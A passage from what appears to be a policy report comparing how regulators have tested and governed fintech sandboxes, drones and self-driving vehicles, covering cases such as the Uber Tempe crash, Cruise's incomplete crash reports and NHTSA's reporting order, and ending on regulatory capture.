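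Nobody seems to have measured whether sandboxes left consumers as a whole better off. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge this or the sandboxes' effect on financial stability.

### Did regulators change their rules?

In a survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a group that promotes access to finance, about half of regulators reported that live tests had led them to change a regulation. About 85% said the sandbox had helped them judge whether their rules were suitable, and 73% said it had taught them about fintech. The first figure isn't directly comparable with Japan's, where three of 33 trials led to reform, because it is a share of regulators rather than of trials. A regulator that ran fifty trials and amended one guideline would be counted in that half. The survey also relied on regulators' assessments of their own sandboxes.

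The clearest examples come from sandboxes devoted to a single question. Malaysia's central bank wanted to know whether banks could check a new customer's identity remotely instead of in person. Two fintech companies and seven banks tested ways to do it, and the central bank published draft requirements in December 2019. In 2017 Thailand's central bank let eight financial institutions test payments by a standard QR code, and approved five of them to offer the service to the public. By the end of 2019 more than 3.7 million merchants accepted QR payments, while only 140,000 took cards. The World Bank notes that Thailand already had a national payment system that the codes could run on, so the sandbox alone doesn't explain how widely they were adopted.

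In both cases the regulator knew before the trials began which rule or standard it might write. A general sandbox like the FCA's accepts whatever products firms propose, which helps it discover unexpected ones but makes it less likely that several trials will produce evidence about the same rule.

Regulators might have learned much of this without live tests. Some regulators the World Bank interviewed credited new rules to open discussion with firms. Advice also reaches many more firms than sandboxes do. In one survey, innovation offices, which answer firms' questions without running trials, had helped 2,163 firms, while sandboxes had helped 180. Singapore's central bank gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75% of applications were withdrawn or turned out not to need a sandbox. In Britain, 13 of the first 50 firms that received direct advice from the FCA later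 raised more than £165 million.

A live test is worth running when the regulator needs to know how customers or software behave in practice. A firm that only wants to know what the law requires can get that answer without one.

### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's financial sandbox, which opened in April 2019, grew much faster than Britain's. Kim's *One Year of Financial Sandbox* reports that the government approved 102 services within about 13 months and that firms had launched 36 of them. Britain's FCA took around two and a half years to accept its first 118 firms. *Overview of Financial Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), published by the Financial Services Commission, which regulates Korean finance and runs the scheme, reports that 16 firms attracted 136.4 billion won of venture capital (roughly $110 million) and that 38 firms created 380 jobs. These figures have no comparison group,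 so they don't show whether the sandbox caused the investment or hiring.

The difference in uptake makes sense given what each sandbox offered. Goo and Heo blame the slow growth of Korean fintech on laws that required approval in advance. Korea's sandbox law lets the government exempt an approved service from specified financial rules for up to two years, with a possible extension. An exemption is valuable to a company of any size if its product would otherwise be illegal, and established financial firms supplied 39 of the 102 services. Britain's restricted licences appealed mostly to start-ups.

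From 2016, Australia had a simpler scheme in which an eligible firm could offer certain products for up to 12 months without a licence, as long as it notified the regulator. The firm did not have to apply or show that its idea was new. It had to stay below 100 retail customers and A$5 million of total customer exposure, follow responsible lending rules and have compensation arrangements. The World Bank points out that this avoids favouritism, since every eligible firm gets the same terms.

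Few firms used the exemption at first, and its design suggests why. It covered only certain products, and its limit of a hundred customers left a small market for a business that needs to show investors it can grow. It also didn't provide a case officer to explain the rules or a selection process that could reassure investors, the two features that seem to have mattered most in Britain. If Cornelli and colleagues are right about why British firms raised more money, an automatic exemption should do little for funding. In September 2020 Australia replaced the exemption with a version that covers more products and lasts up to two years.

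The FCA's careful selection makes admission valuable, but it also takes staff time and gives some firms an advantage over others. Australia's exemption costs little to run and is fair, but the regulator learns less from it because nobody designs the test around a question or reviews the results with the firm. Korea's waivers allow products that neither of the other schemes would, so they rely more on the government's judgement about which rules customers can do without.

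### Hilary Allen's objection

The American law professor Hilary Allen argues in the influential paper *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) that sandboxes trade consumer protection for innovation and miss risks to the financial system as a whole.

The usual reply is that trials are small and supervised. This answers the first half of the objection fairly well, at least in Britain, where firms mostly tested under restricted licences and extra protections. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value without interest, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it had to make the loans. A customer in that trial was arguably safer than one who bought a similar product from an ordinary firm.

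Some sandboxes protected consumers less than others. Australia's exemption limited harm but involved no check on the product beforehand, and some regulators told the World Bank that they had no consumer safeguards. A sandbox can also harm people who never took part if the public takes admission as proof that a product is safe, a problem some critics call "riskwashing".

A small trial can't reveal harms that appear only at scale, including the system-wide risk that arises when many firms make the same mistake. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tested the machine-learning model that the American lender Upstart uses to decide who gets a loan. It reported in 2019 that the model approved 27% more borrowers than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower. These results came from one lender in a growing economy, so they could not show what would happen if dozens of lenders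 relied on similar models and a recession hit. The World Bank noted in 2020 that the effect of the pandemic was still unknown.

The sandbox's successes could make this problem worse. If admission brings in investors within months, a firm may grow well beyond the scale at which it was tested. And if Hellmann and colleagues are right that other start-ups follow, limiting one firm's customers does not limit the total number of people who use that kind of product.

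Regulators have to deal with these risks through ordinary supervision after the trial. The FCA arranged dedicated supervisors for some newly licensed firms that had used its advice service, but only for the first year, and a recession may not occur in that time.

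## How did drone trials turn into rules?

Aviation regulators allowed drone flights in stages. They gave permission case by case, starting with the flights that could do the least harm, and tried to replace permissions with general rules as they gained experience. Fintech regulators, by contrast, mostly tested a product once, on a small scale, and left later problems to ordinary supervision. Japan and the United States both took the staged approach to drones, with quite different results for flights beyond the pilot's sight.

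### Japan's flight levels

Japan began regulating drones in December 2015, when an amended Civil Aeronautics Act made operators ask permission for riskier flights, such as those at night or over crowded districts. The following year, officials and companies agreed on a roadmap with four levels:

- Level 1: a pilot steers the drone by hand and keeps it in sight.
- Level 2: the drone flies itself, but the pilot can still see it.
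- Level 3: the drone flies out of sight over places with almost nobody in them, such as rivers and forests.
- Level 4: the drone flies out of sight over populated areas.

A drone that fails at Level 3 will probably land in a field, but at Level 4 it may land on someone who never agreed to the risk. The transport ministry therefore allowed Level 3 flights several years before Level 4. Japan Post made the first Level 3 deliveries in November 2018, between two post offices in Fukushima. Level 4 flights were not allowed until 5 December 2022, when a further amendment to the act took effect.

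The 2022 amendment opened a new category of flight, Level 4, and set three conditions for it. The drone needs a first-class certificate, which means inspectors have checked its design, manufacture and condition. The pilot needs a first-class licence, which involves written, practical and physical tests. The ministry must also approve the operation in advance, after assessing the risks on the ground and in the air.

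For less risky flights, the same law replaced permission with a general rule. If a drone weighs under 25 kg and has a second-class certificate, a pilot with a second-class licence can fly it at night or out of sight without asking the ministry, as long as they follow set safety procedures and keep bystanders away. The state checks the aircraft and the pilot in advance instead of checking each flight.

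Level 3.5 came a year later, in December 2023. Level 3 was expensive because operators had to post observers or signs along the route and stop the drone before it crossed a road. Under Level 3.5, a licensed and insured pilot can check the ground through the drone's camera and cross without stopping. The ministry could make this change by revising its own permit criteria, without a new act of parliament.

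### Trials in the special zones

Much of the evidence for the next changes comes from National Strategic Special Zones, areas where the government tries out reforms to particular rules. Each trial starts with the rule the applicants want changed, much like Malaysia's trials of remote identity checks. Eight of the 17 projects in the Cabinet Office's summary for fiscal 2025 were about drones.

In one trial, the drone maker Eames Robotics wanted to fly at Level 4 anywhere within an area of Fukushima, instead of along a single approved line. No rule forbade this, but nobody had ever applied to do it, so there was no guidance on what an application should contain. Operators normally count the traffic under a route and fly it in advance to check the radio signal, which becomes impractical over a whole area. The team compared its own traffic counts with the national road census, and its signal readings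 with a computer simulation. The results roughly agreed in both cases, so the census and simulation may be good enough to use instead.

The team also studied flights over railways and concluded that a drone could cross safely if it stayed at least 30 metres above the overhead wires, though this conclusion applies only to one model of drone on one stretch of track.

Permits are also short, normally lasting one month for flights over bystanders and three months for other flights, while a delivery service needs about three years to become a business. The Fukushima team proposed longer permits for operators that update their own safety measures and report any change of pilot or aircraft. This would move part of the risk assessment from the ministry to operators.

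Another trial tested whether software could replace the person who watches the camera at Level 3.5. During an inspection, the camera has to point at the structure, so nobody can use it to look for passers-by. The printing company TOPPAN and its partners made 50 test flights over two days at a small dam. Their detector sometimes mistook objects for people but never missed a person. The result is encouraging but based on little data. Even if all 50 flights had tested detection, the true miss rate could still be about 6%.

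A trial in the mountains of Nagano showed how a safety limit can make drone delivery more expensive. A battery-powered drone could carry only about 3 kg to a mountain hut and back, and the team expected its deliveries to cost about 40% more than current ones, which are mainly by helicopter. Deliveries by a petrol-engine drone with a take-off weight of up to 310 kg would cost about 30% less than current ones. But manufacturing law puts drones above 150 kg in a different class, and the team wants to raise that threshold to 600 kg.

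In all three projects, the companies that wanted the change ran the trial and found in favour of it. The ministry still has to decide whether it agrees.

### Japan's reforms of 2025 and 2026

The reforms that followed were mostly small. In March 2025 the transport ministry let operators use its standard flight manual in rain or stronger wind, instead of writing their own, provided the drone's maker says it can fly in those conditions. In November 2025, after bears had come into towns, the ministry clarified that drone flights to deal with them could qualify for the search-and-rescue exemption.

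A larger change was due by March 2026. Under a plan the Cabinet Office prepared in January, farmers could use drones to spray crops beyond the pilot's sight without a permit if the drone and pilot met requirements such as certification and licensing. This extends the 2022 approach of checking the drone and pilot instead of the flight.

The licence system already needs changes. Candidates for a licence to fly drones that take off vertically and then cruise like a plane must take off and land manually on a runway, although in practice these drones fly automatically and use no runway. The June 2026 reform proposals include a new test, and the Cabinet Office expects a decision in fiscal 2026.

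### From exemptions to Part 107

In the United States, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2012 to integrate drones into the national airspace. The timeline in the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) starts with individual exemptions in 2014, then lists compulsory registration in 2015 and a general rule, Part 107, in 2016. Part 107 lets a certified pilot fly a drone of less than 55 pounds (25 kg) by day, within sight and generally no higher than 400 feet. Operators can apply for a waiver for many other kinds of flight by explaining how they will keep the flight safe.

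Night flights are an example of a waiver becoming a rule. They were the most common reason for a waiver in the early years, so the FAA kept reviewing similar applications and attaching similar conditions. Since April 2021, pilots have been able to fly at night without a waiver if they have completed updated training or testing and the drone has a light visible for three miles, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

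Flights beyond the pilot's sight were much harder to standardise. Under the Integration Pilot Program, which ran from 2017 to 2020, the FAA worked with state, local and tribal governments and their partner companies on more complex flights. Its successor, BEYOND, began in October 2020 and aimed to move such flights from waivers to established rules. During BEYOND the FAA got much better at handling waivers, approving 1,229 operations beyond the pilot's sight in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. Faster waivers helped operators, but may also have made a general rule seem less urgent.

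An advisory committee gave the FAA its recommendations for such a rule in March 2022. Robbins, of the drone industry association AUVSI, complained to Congress 39 months later that there was still no draft. The FAA published a draft on 7 August 2025.

### Part 108

The draft rule, Part 108, would replace most waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight with two kinds of standing approval. Simpler operations would need a permit. Operators that use larger aircraft or fleets, or want more freedom to fly over people, would need a certificate and further safety procedures, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. The FAA would approve the area of operation, and drones would normally stay below 400 feet. Some staff would have to pass a government security check. A companion rule, Part 146, would cover companies that supply services such as traffic data.

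By 3 December 2026 the FAA had not issued the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory review office had been examining the rule since 10 July, and that Congress's deadline was 7 December. President Trump's June 2025 executive order had set an earlier deadline, which DroneXL (2026) gives as 1 February 2026 and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) as 2 April. The FAA missed both dates. Operators therefore still need a waiver or an exemption.

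The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. A drone pilot normally has to avoid crewed aircraft. Under the draft, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to avoid the drone, although not near airports or over the most crowded areas. The burden would fall on private pilots without broadcasting equipment. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on this question. The next month, GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) recommended that the FAA plan more concretely for how drones will communicate with and avoid other aircraft.

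### What auditors found in the trial data

Even years of trials did not settle how drones avoid other aircraft, and audits by the Department of Transportation's inspector general help explain why.

By the end of its first phase, BEYOND had recorded 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond the pilot's sight. Operators flew fewer than 763 of these (under 2%) without a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the drone and the sky around it. The programme therefore produced little evidence about drones that have to detect other aircraft by themselves, the case a general rule most needs to cover.

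Even this figure is unreliable. The FAA's records listed one operator as using observers, but the operator told the auditors it had flown without them. The auditors also found mismatched flight counts and operators listed under the wrong programme. Companies gathered other evidence under waivers outside BEYOND, but it was scattered across FAA offices, and the auditors recommended a single searchable database.

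The FAA had improved its data collection by introducing standard forms, partly on GAO's advice, but the inspector general concluded that it was not using comprehensive data to inform its rules. The team drafting the rule had also decided that it no longer needed data on social and economic benefits, although collecting such data was one of BEYOND's goals. Four of the eight lead participants said that the programme's targets did not suit their operations, and all but one had seen their FAA programme manager replaced, according to DRONELIFE (2025).

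Earlier audits had given similar warnings. DOT OIG (2022), the inspector general's review of the first pilot programme, found problems with planning and data requirements, and warned that BEYOND had inherited some of them. In September 2022, the same office found that the FAA had not decided how it would use a separate pilot of drone traffic management.

Regulators did learn from the trials, but they used more of what they learned to speed up waivers than to write the general rule. The FAA accepted all seven recommendations of the BEYOND audit and planned to implement them by May 2026. In August 2026 it announced that it would choose eight new participants for a second phase, with revised performance measures (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). Their flights will come too late to inform the version of Part 108 that went to the White House in July.

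### How long it took

| Type of flight | First permission or trial | General rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, in sight by day | 2014 | 2016 | About 2 years |
| US, in sight at night | 2016 | 2021 | Just under 5 years |
| US, beyond sight | 2016 | None by 3 December 2026 | Over 10 years |
| Japan, beyond sight over populated areas | 2018 | 2022 | About 4 years |

The Japanese figure counts from the first Level 3 flight. Counting from 2015, when Japan began issuing permits, gives seven years. Japan also had an easier goal, because its 2022 law still requires approval for Level 4 operations, whereas Part 108 is meant to make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. American companies could start work without waiting for the rule. In July 2024 the FAA let several operators fly beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace in North Texas.

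### Why regulators could proceed in stages

Drones suit this approach because a regulator can limit the damage before it knows how often they fail. A light drone hits the ground with less force than a heavy one, and a low flight over a forest endangers few people or aircraft. The regulator can set separate limits on weight, altitude and location, and relax them one at a time. Unlike a faulty drone, which can fall only on what is beneath it, copies of a faulty AI model could fail in many places at once.

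The regulator can use registration to identify who is responsible for a drone, and a crash usually leaves wreckage, a witness or a complaint from a neighbour. If something goes wrong, the authorities can withdraw a permit, a licence or an aircraft's certificate, and the drone has to stay on the ground.

These safeguards were weaker in practice. FAA officials told GAO that radar often fails to record small drones and that pilots struggle to identify them, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*. A near miss may therefore leave no reliable record. Enforcement was also limited in the early years. DOT OIG (2016) found that the FAA took little action against operators who broke the rules, preferring to educate them, and that its inspectors mostly responded to incidents after someone reported them.

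## What happened when self-driving vehicles were tested under light rules?

Testing self-driving cars in city traffic exposes bystanders to some of the risk from the first day, whereas drone regulators could begin with flights over forests and rivers. Arizona, California and Japan asked very different things of companies that wanted to test, and each then had to deal with a collision.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. Self-driving software doesn't fit neatly into this division because it is part of the vehicle and also drives it. Engineers grade this software by level, on a scale unrelated to Japan's drone levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the driver must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within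 a set area or under set conditions.

| | Arizona, 2018 | California, 2023 | Japan, since April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | No application; a written statement if nobody is in the car | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service | A permit for each Level 4 service |
| Data duties | None beyond those for ordinary cars | Crash reports and a yearly count of disengagements | Accident reports to the police |
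| Power to stop | The governor can tell the transport department to suspend a company | The motor vehicle department can suspend a permit | The local public safety commission can suspend or revoke a permit |
| Main incident | Pedestrian killed; suspension after 8 days | Pedestrian dragged; suspension after 22 days | Parked bicycle hit; service stopped for over four months |

### Arizona and the Uber crash

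Arizona required almost nothing of companies testing self-driving cars. An executive order in August 2015 let them test with or without a person in the car, as long as someone could direct it if necessary. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required a written statement for cars with nobody inside. Companies could send it up to 60 days after they started, and the state had no process for checking it. Uber didn't file a statement because it always kept a person in the car.

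On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, reconstructed the last seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

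- 5.6 seconds before impact, the sensors detected her. The software labelled her a vehicle, then kept changing the label, and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm.
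- When that second ended, the car still did not brake hard, because Uber's design allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent a crash, not if it could merely soften one.
- The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before.

Faults like these are normal in a prototype, and the NTSB was more critical of the missing safeguards around it. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest the braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

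Uber already had evidence of the danger. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators often met people crossing mid-block. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet it rarely checked the cameras that faced them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. Arizona could have asked about all this before the first test, but its rules included no step at which Uber would have reported it.

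The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the Tempe crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. When it resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and drove no faster than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. The test was easier to pass because the engineers knew what had gone wrong, but the result suggests that the company had learned something.

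Arizona changed much less. In November 2019, any other developer could still test there just as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber had also been testing, did more in response to the accident. Its transport department issued guidance in July 2018 that asked developers for a risk management plan and, for testing above 25 mph, either a second operator or extra training. Officials told the NTSB that the accident had strongly influenced the guidance. The permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied for one, apparently because they valued the state's approval. The department sent every application back for more detail before granting it.

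### California and the Cruise crash

California has required permits for self-driving vehicles since 2014. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one for testing with a person in the car, another for testing without one, and a third for public service. To get the first, a company must train its operators and test the vehicles in controlled conditions. The second also requires constant remote monitoring. By January 2019 the DMV had approved 62 permits for testing with a person in the car, one for testing without (to Waymo, Google's sister company), and none for public service. A separate state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates passenger services.

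Companies must report crashes and, once a year, how often the software disengaged (handed over control or had a person take it). The NTSB relays the criticism that a cautious company, whose software hands over control at the first doubt, will report more disengagements than one that lets its software carry on in risky situations. If the public treats the count as a safety score, it will favor the less cautious company.

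By 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running a paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco. Its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the most detailed account of what followed, in a report that Cruise filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024).

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

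Early news stories blamed Cruise alone and left out the Nissan. Executives spent the night trying to correct this. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and to let officials ask questions. Nobody planned to mention the dragging aloud, and what each audience learned therefore depended largely on the internet connection:

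- NHTSA's copy of the video did not play through to the dragging during the call. Cruise sent the file later that day, along with a written crash report that left the dragging out.
- The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and that it heard about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had played.
- San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.
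- Reporters saw a shorter clip that ended before the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise's leaders left, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). GM stopped funding the driverless taxi business in December 2024.

The fines arrived more slowly, and they were small:

- The CPUC settled for $112,500 in June 2024. The possible fine had been $1.5 million, and Cruise had first offered $75,000.
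- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024. Under a three-year agreement, Cruise had to run a compliance programme and report on it annually, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it failed to.

Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is disputed. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's report described Cruise's internal discussions at length and GM's not at all. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of filing a false record with intent to impede,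 obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which counts against an intention to hide the dragging. But it also left the dragging out of a second written report ten days after the crash, when the confusion of the first night no longer excused the omission.

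### Japan and the Eiheiji carts

The 2022 amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act that opened public roads to shared scooters also created a permit for Level 4 self-driving services, available from April 2023. An operator applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, with a plan for the route, hours and vehicles. The transport ministry must have already approved the vehicle's driving system. The commission consults the local mayor. The operator must appoint a supervisor who rides along or watches remotely.

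The first service opened in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui. Electric carts carried passengers at up to 12 km/h along about two kilometres of a former railway line closed to ordinary cars. In October 2023 a cart touched a bicycle parked beside the path. Nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service. The developers traced the collision to image-recognition software trained on too few pictures of bicycles without riders. They retrained it, and service resumed in March 2024.

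The car in Tempe had been travelling at 45 mph, about six times as fast as the Japanese vehicle, so a similar failure to recognise a bicycle had a far worse result. Like the drone regulators, the Japanese authorities had limited the damage in advance by choosing where and how fast the vehicle could travel. But tests on two kilometres of quiet path produce little evidence about city traffic, and a commercial taxi company would struggle to survive a stoppage of more than four months over a scratched bicycle.

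Deployment has been slow. The Cabinet Office expects Japanese carmakers to start selling "Level 2++" cars in fiscal 2027. These cars handle much of the driving but still need an attentive driver, and the government sees them as a step towards Level 4. It expects development to become cheaper and quicker because newer systems learn to drive from data, while older ones followed rules that engineers wrote for each situation.

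The June 2026 reform proposals contain three measures for self-driving cars. Companies will get a publicised channel for asking how the Road Traffic Act applies to them, and officials will share past answers. The government will certify the better Level 2++ cars, partly to make the public more accepting of automation, so it is worth watching how demanding the certificate is. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates air, rail and sea accidents, may start investigating crashes at Level 3 and above, including those of private cars. Officials have until March 2027 to decide whether it will, and the change may need a new law.

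Japan is likely to make more reforms. In November 2026 its Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began discussing which other rules hold back AI and self-driving cars, and it aims to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Until 2021, NHTSA had no reliable way to know how often automated cars crashed. Its older reporting rules covered only some deaths and injuries. Manufacturers had to report a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect. They reported quarterly and did not have to say whether the car had automated features. Companies that operated self-driving cars but did not make them usually reported nothing.

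In June 2021 NHTSA used its power under the vehicle safety law to order named companies to report crashes. The order covers self-driving cars and Level 2 driver assistance, including prototypes, and applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. A company must therefore still report a crash if the software handed over control just before impact.

Under the version in force when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and then had to file an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed this from June 2025:

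- Companies have five days to report serious crashes, and they update a report only when they learn something materially new.
- They report a self-driving car's minor collisions monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or their car struck something rather than being struck.
- When several companies are responsible for one car, a single report is normally enough.

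The penalty for late, incomplete or untruthful reports is up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order lasts three years, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that the changes cut the companies' paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Duplicate reports had sometimes confused investigators, so some of the paperwork was clearly worth cutting. The case for the longer deadline is weaker. NHTSA argues that its staff often took days to follow up anyway, and that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash. Cruise did contact NHTSA directly within a day, but left out the most important fact. It omitted that fact again in the written report due the same day, and that report became the basis of the criminal charge.

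The reforms kept the order, although a transition team for President Trump had reportedly recommended scrapping it. Consumer Reports (2025), which had campaigned to keep the order, welcomed this but said the changes did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

The data have helped NHTSA get faulty software fixed. By 2023 it had used them to encourage several voluntary recalls, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which tests self-driving cars in Texas, after 16 reported crashes, some of them caused by cars changing lanes into other vehicles. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and the only known injury was minor. Avride recalled 223 vehicles on 20 August, about three and a half months after the investigation opened, and was due to update all of them by the end of the month (The Machine Record,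 *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*).

General rules have come much more slowly. NHTSA published its first policy on automated vehicles in 2016 and invited companies to assess their own safety. The NTSB wanted those assessments to be mandatory. Ten years later, NHTSA is preparing to ask the public how it should test self-driving cars. The plan, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, calls for repeatable tests of specific driving skills and for ways to predict and track safety. NHTSA hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

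Crash reports alone can't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because the order doesn't require companies to report miles driven. A company with many crashes may simply have many cars. Avride said in response to the investigation that its incidents per mile had fallen steadily, but nobody can check this from the federal reports.

### How safe driverless cars are now

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes its mileage, and its safety record is good. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

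The researchers work for the company, and their estimates for human drivers have to allow for minor crashes that people never report. Serious crashes are also rare enough that the 85% has a wide margin of error, and the record is too short to compare death rates conclusively. Still, these problems don't easily explain such a large gap. Staged permission in California and light rules in Arizona both allowed the growth of a service that probably prevents injuries, and a ban after Tempe would have held back that benefit.

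The figures come from ordinary streets and don't cover everything Waymo's cars now do. By July 2026 the company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a flaw can affect all of them, unlike the mistakes of one bad human driver. For the same reason, one update can quickly correct them all.

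Some of the harm doesn't appear in crash statistics. If a patient reaches hospital late because a driverless taxi was in the way, no one has to report that as a crash. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that driverless cars have driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and that in July 2026 NHTSA gave companies until the end of that month to present solutions.

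### Permits, fines and truthful reports

Cruise's three fines totaled about $2.1 million and came between eight and thirteen months after the crash. California's DMV suspended the company's permit 22 days after the crash, which immediately stopped its driverless service statewide. The fines were a minor expense for a company backed by GM, but losing the permit threatened the business. The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, so the agency did not have to win a court case first.

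Arizona's governor stopped Uber even faster, so a state can make it easy to start testing and still have the power to stop a company. But Arizona had no information that would have justified using that power earlier. California required more information, but after the crash it relied on Cruise to supply it, and for a time Cruise did not. The DMV learned of the omission because other agencies had seen the full video. If Cruise had answered to only one regulator, and a bad internet connection had kept that regulator from seeing the full video, the omission could have lasted much longer.

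A crash on a city street also has witnesses. In this case, police officers, firefighters and a badly injured woman knew that something serious had happened. The regulators already knew about the crash and were missing one fact about it, but an operator whose failures happen out of sight could leave the whole event unreported.

NHTSA is in a weaker position than California. It can demand data, investigate and order recalls, but American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so there is no federal permit to withdraw. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that they met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, after the cars had started carrying passengers, to examine the basis for that certification, particularly how far Tesla had relied on deciding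 that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

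## Do sandboxes lead regulators to serve the firms they oversee?

Several agencies oversaw Cruise, but a firm in a sandbox may answer to only one. The agency's officials work with the firm in private for months, and critics worry that they come to adopt the firm's point of view. This is plausible, but few researchers have tried to measure it.

### How an industry captures its regulator

In the classic account, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. They can do this because politicians want donations and officials may want a well-paid job later. Stigler thought established firms would mostly use this influence to keep competitors out. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes an opposite pattern, called corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive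 capture is the more obvious danger in a sandbox, since sandboxes are often designed to relax rules.

An honest regulator can also end up serving an industry because it depends on the industry for information. If only the firm understands its product, the regulator has to work with the firm's data and description of the problem. Firms can exploit this by withholding facts, or by overwhelming an agency with technical material it must legally consider.

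The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, adds a less visible mechanism. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people who seem to belong to their own group, who have high status or whom they know socially. In the experiments he cites, people trusted members of their own group more even when the groups were arbitrary. Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff from the new American consumer finance agency. An employee of the bank's own regulator was in the room, and said "No, I'm one of you" when a bank executive mistook the employee for one of the visitors.

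### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far too easily. They would require three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence could contradict;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

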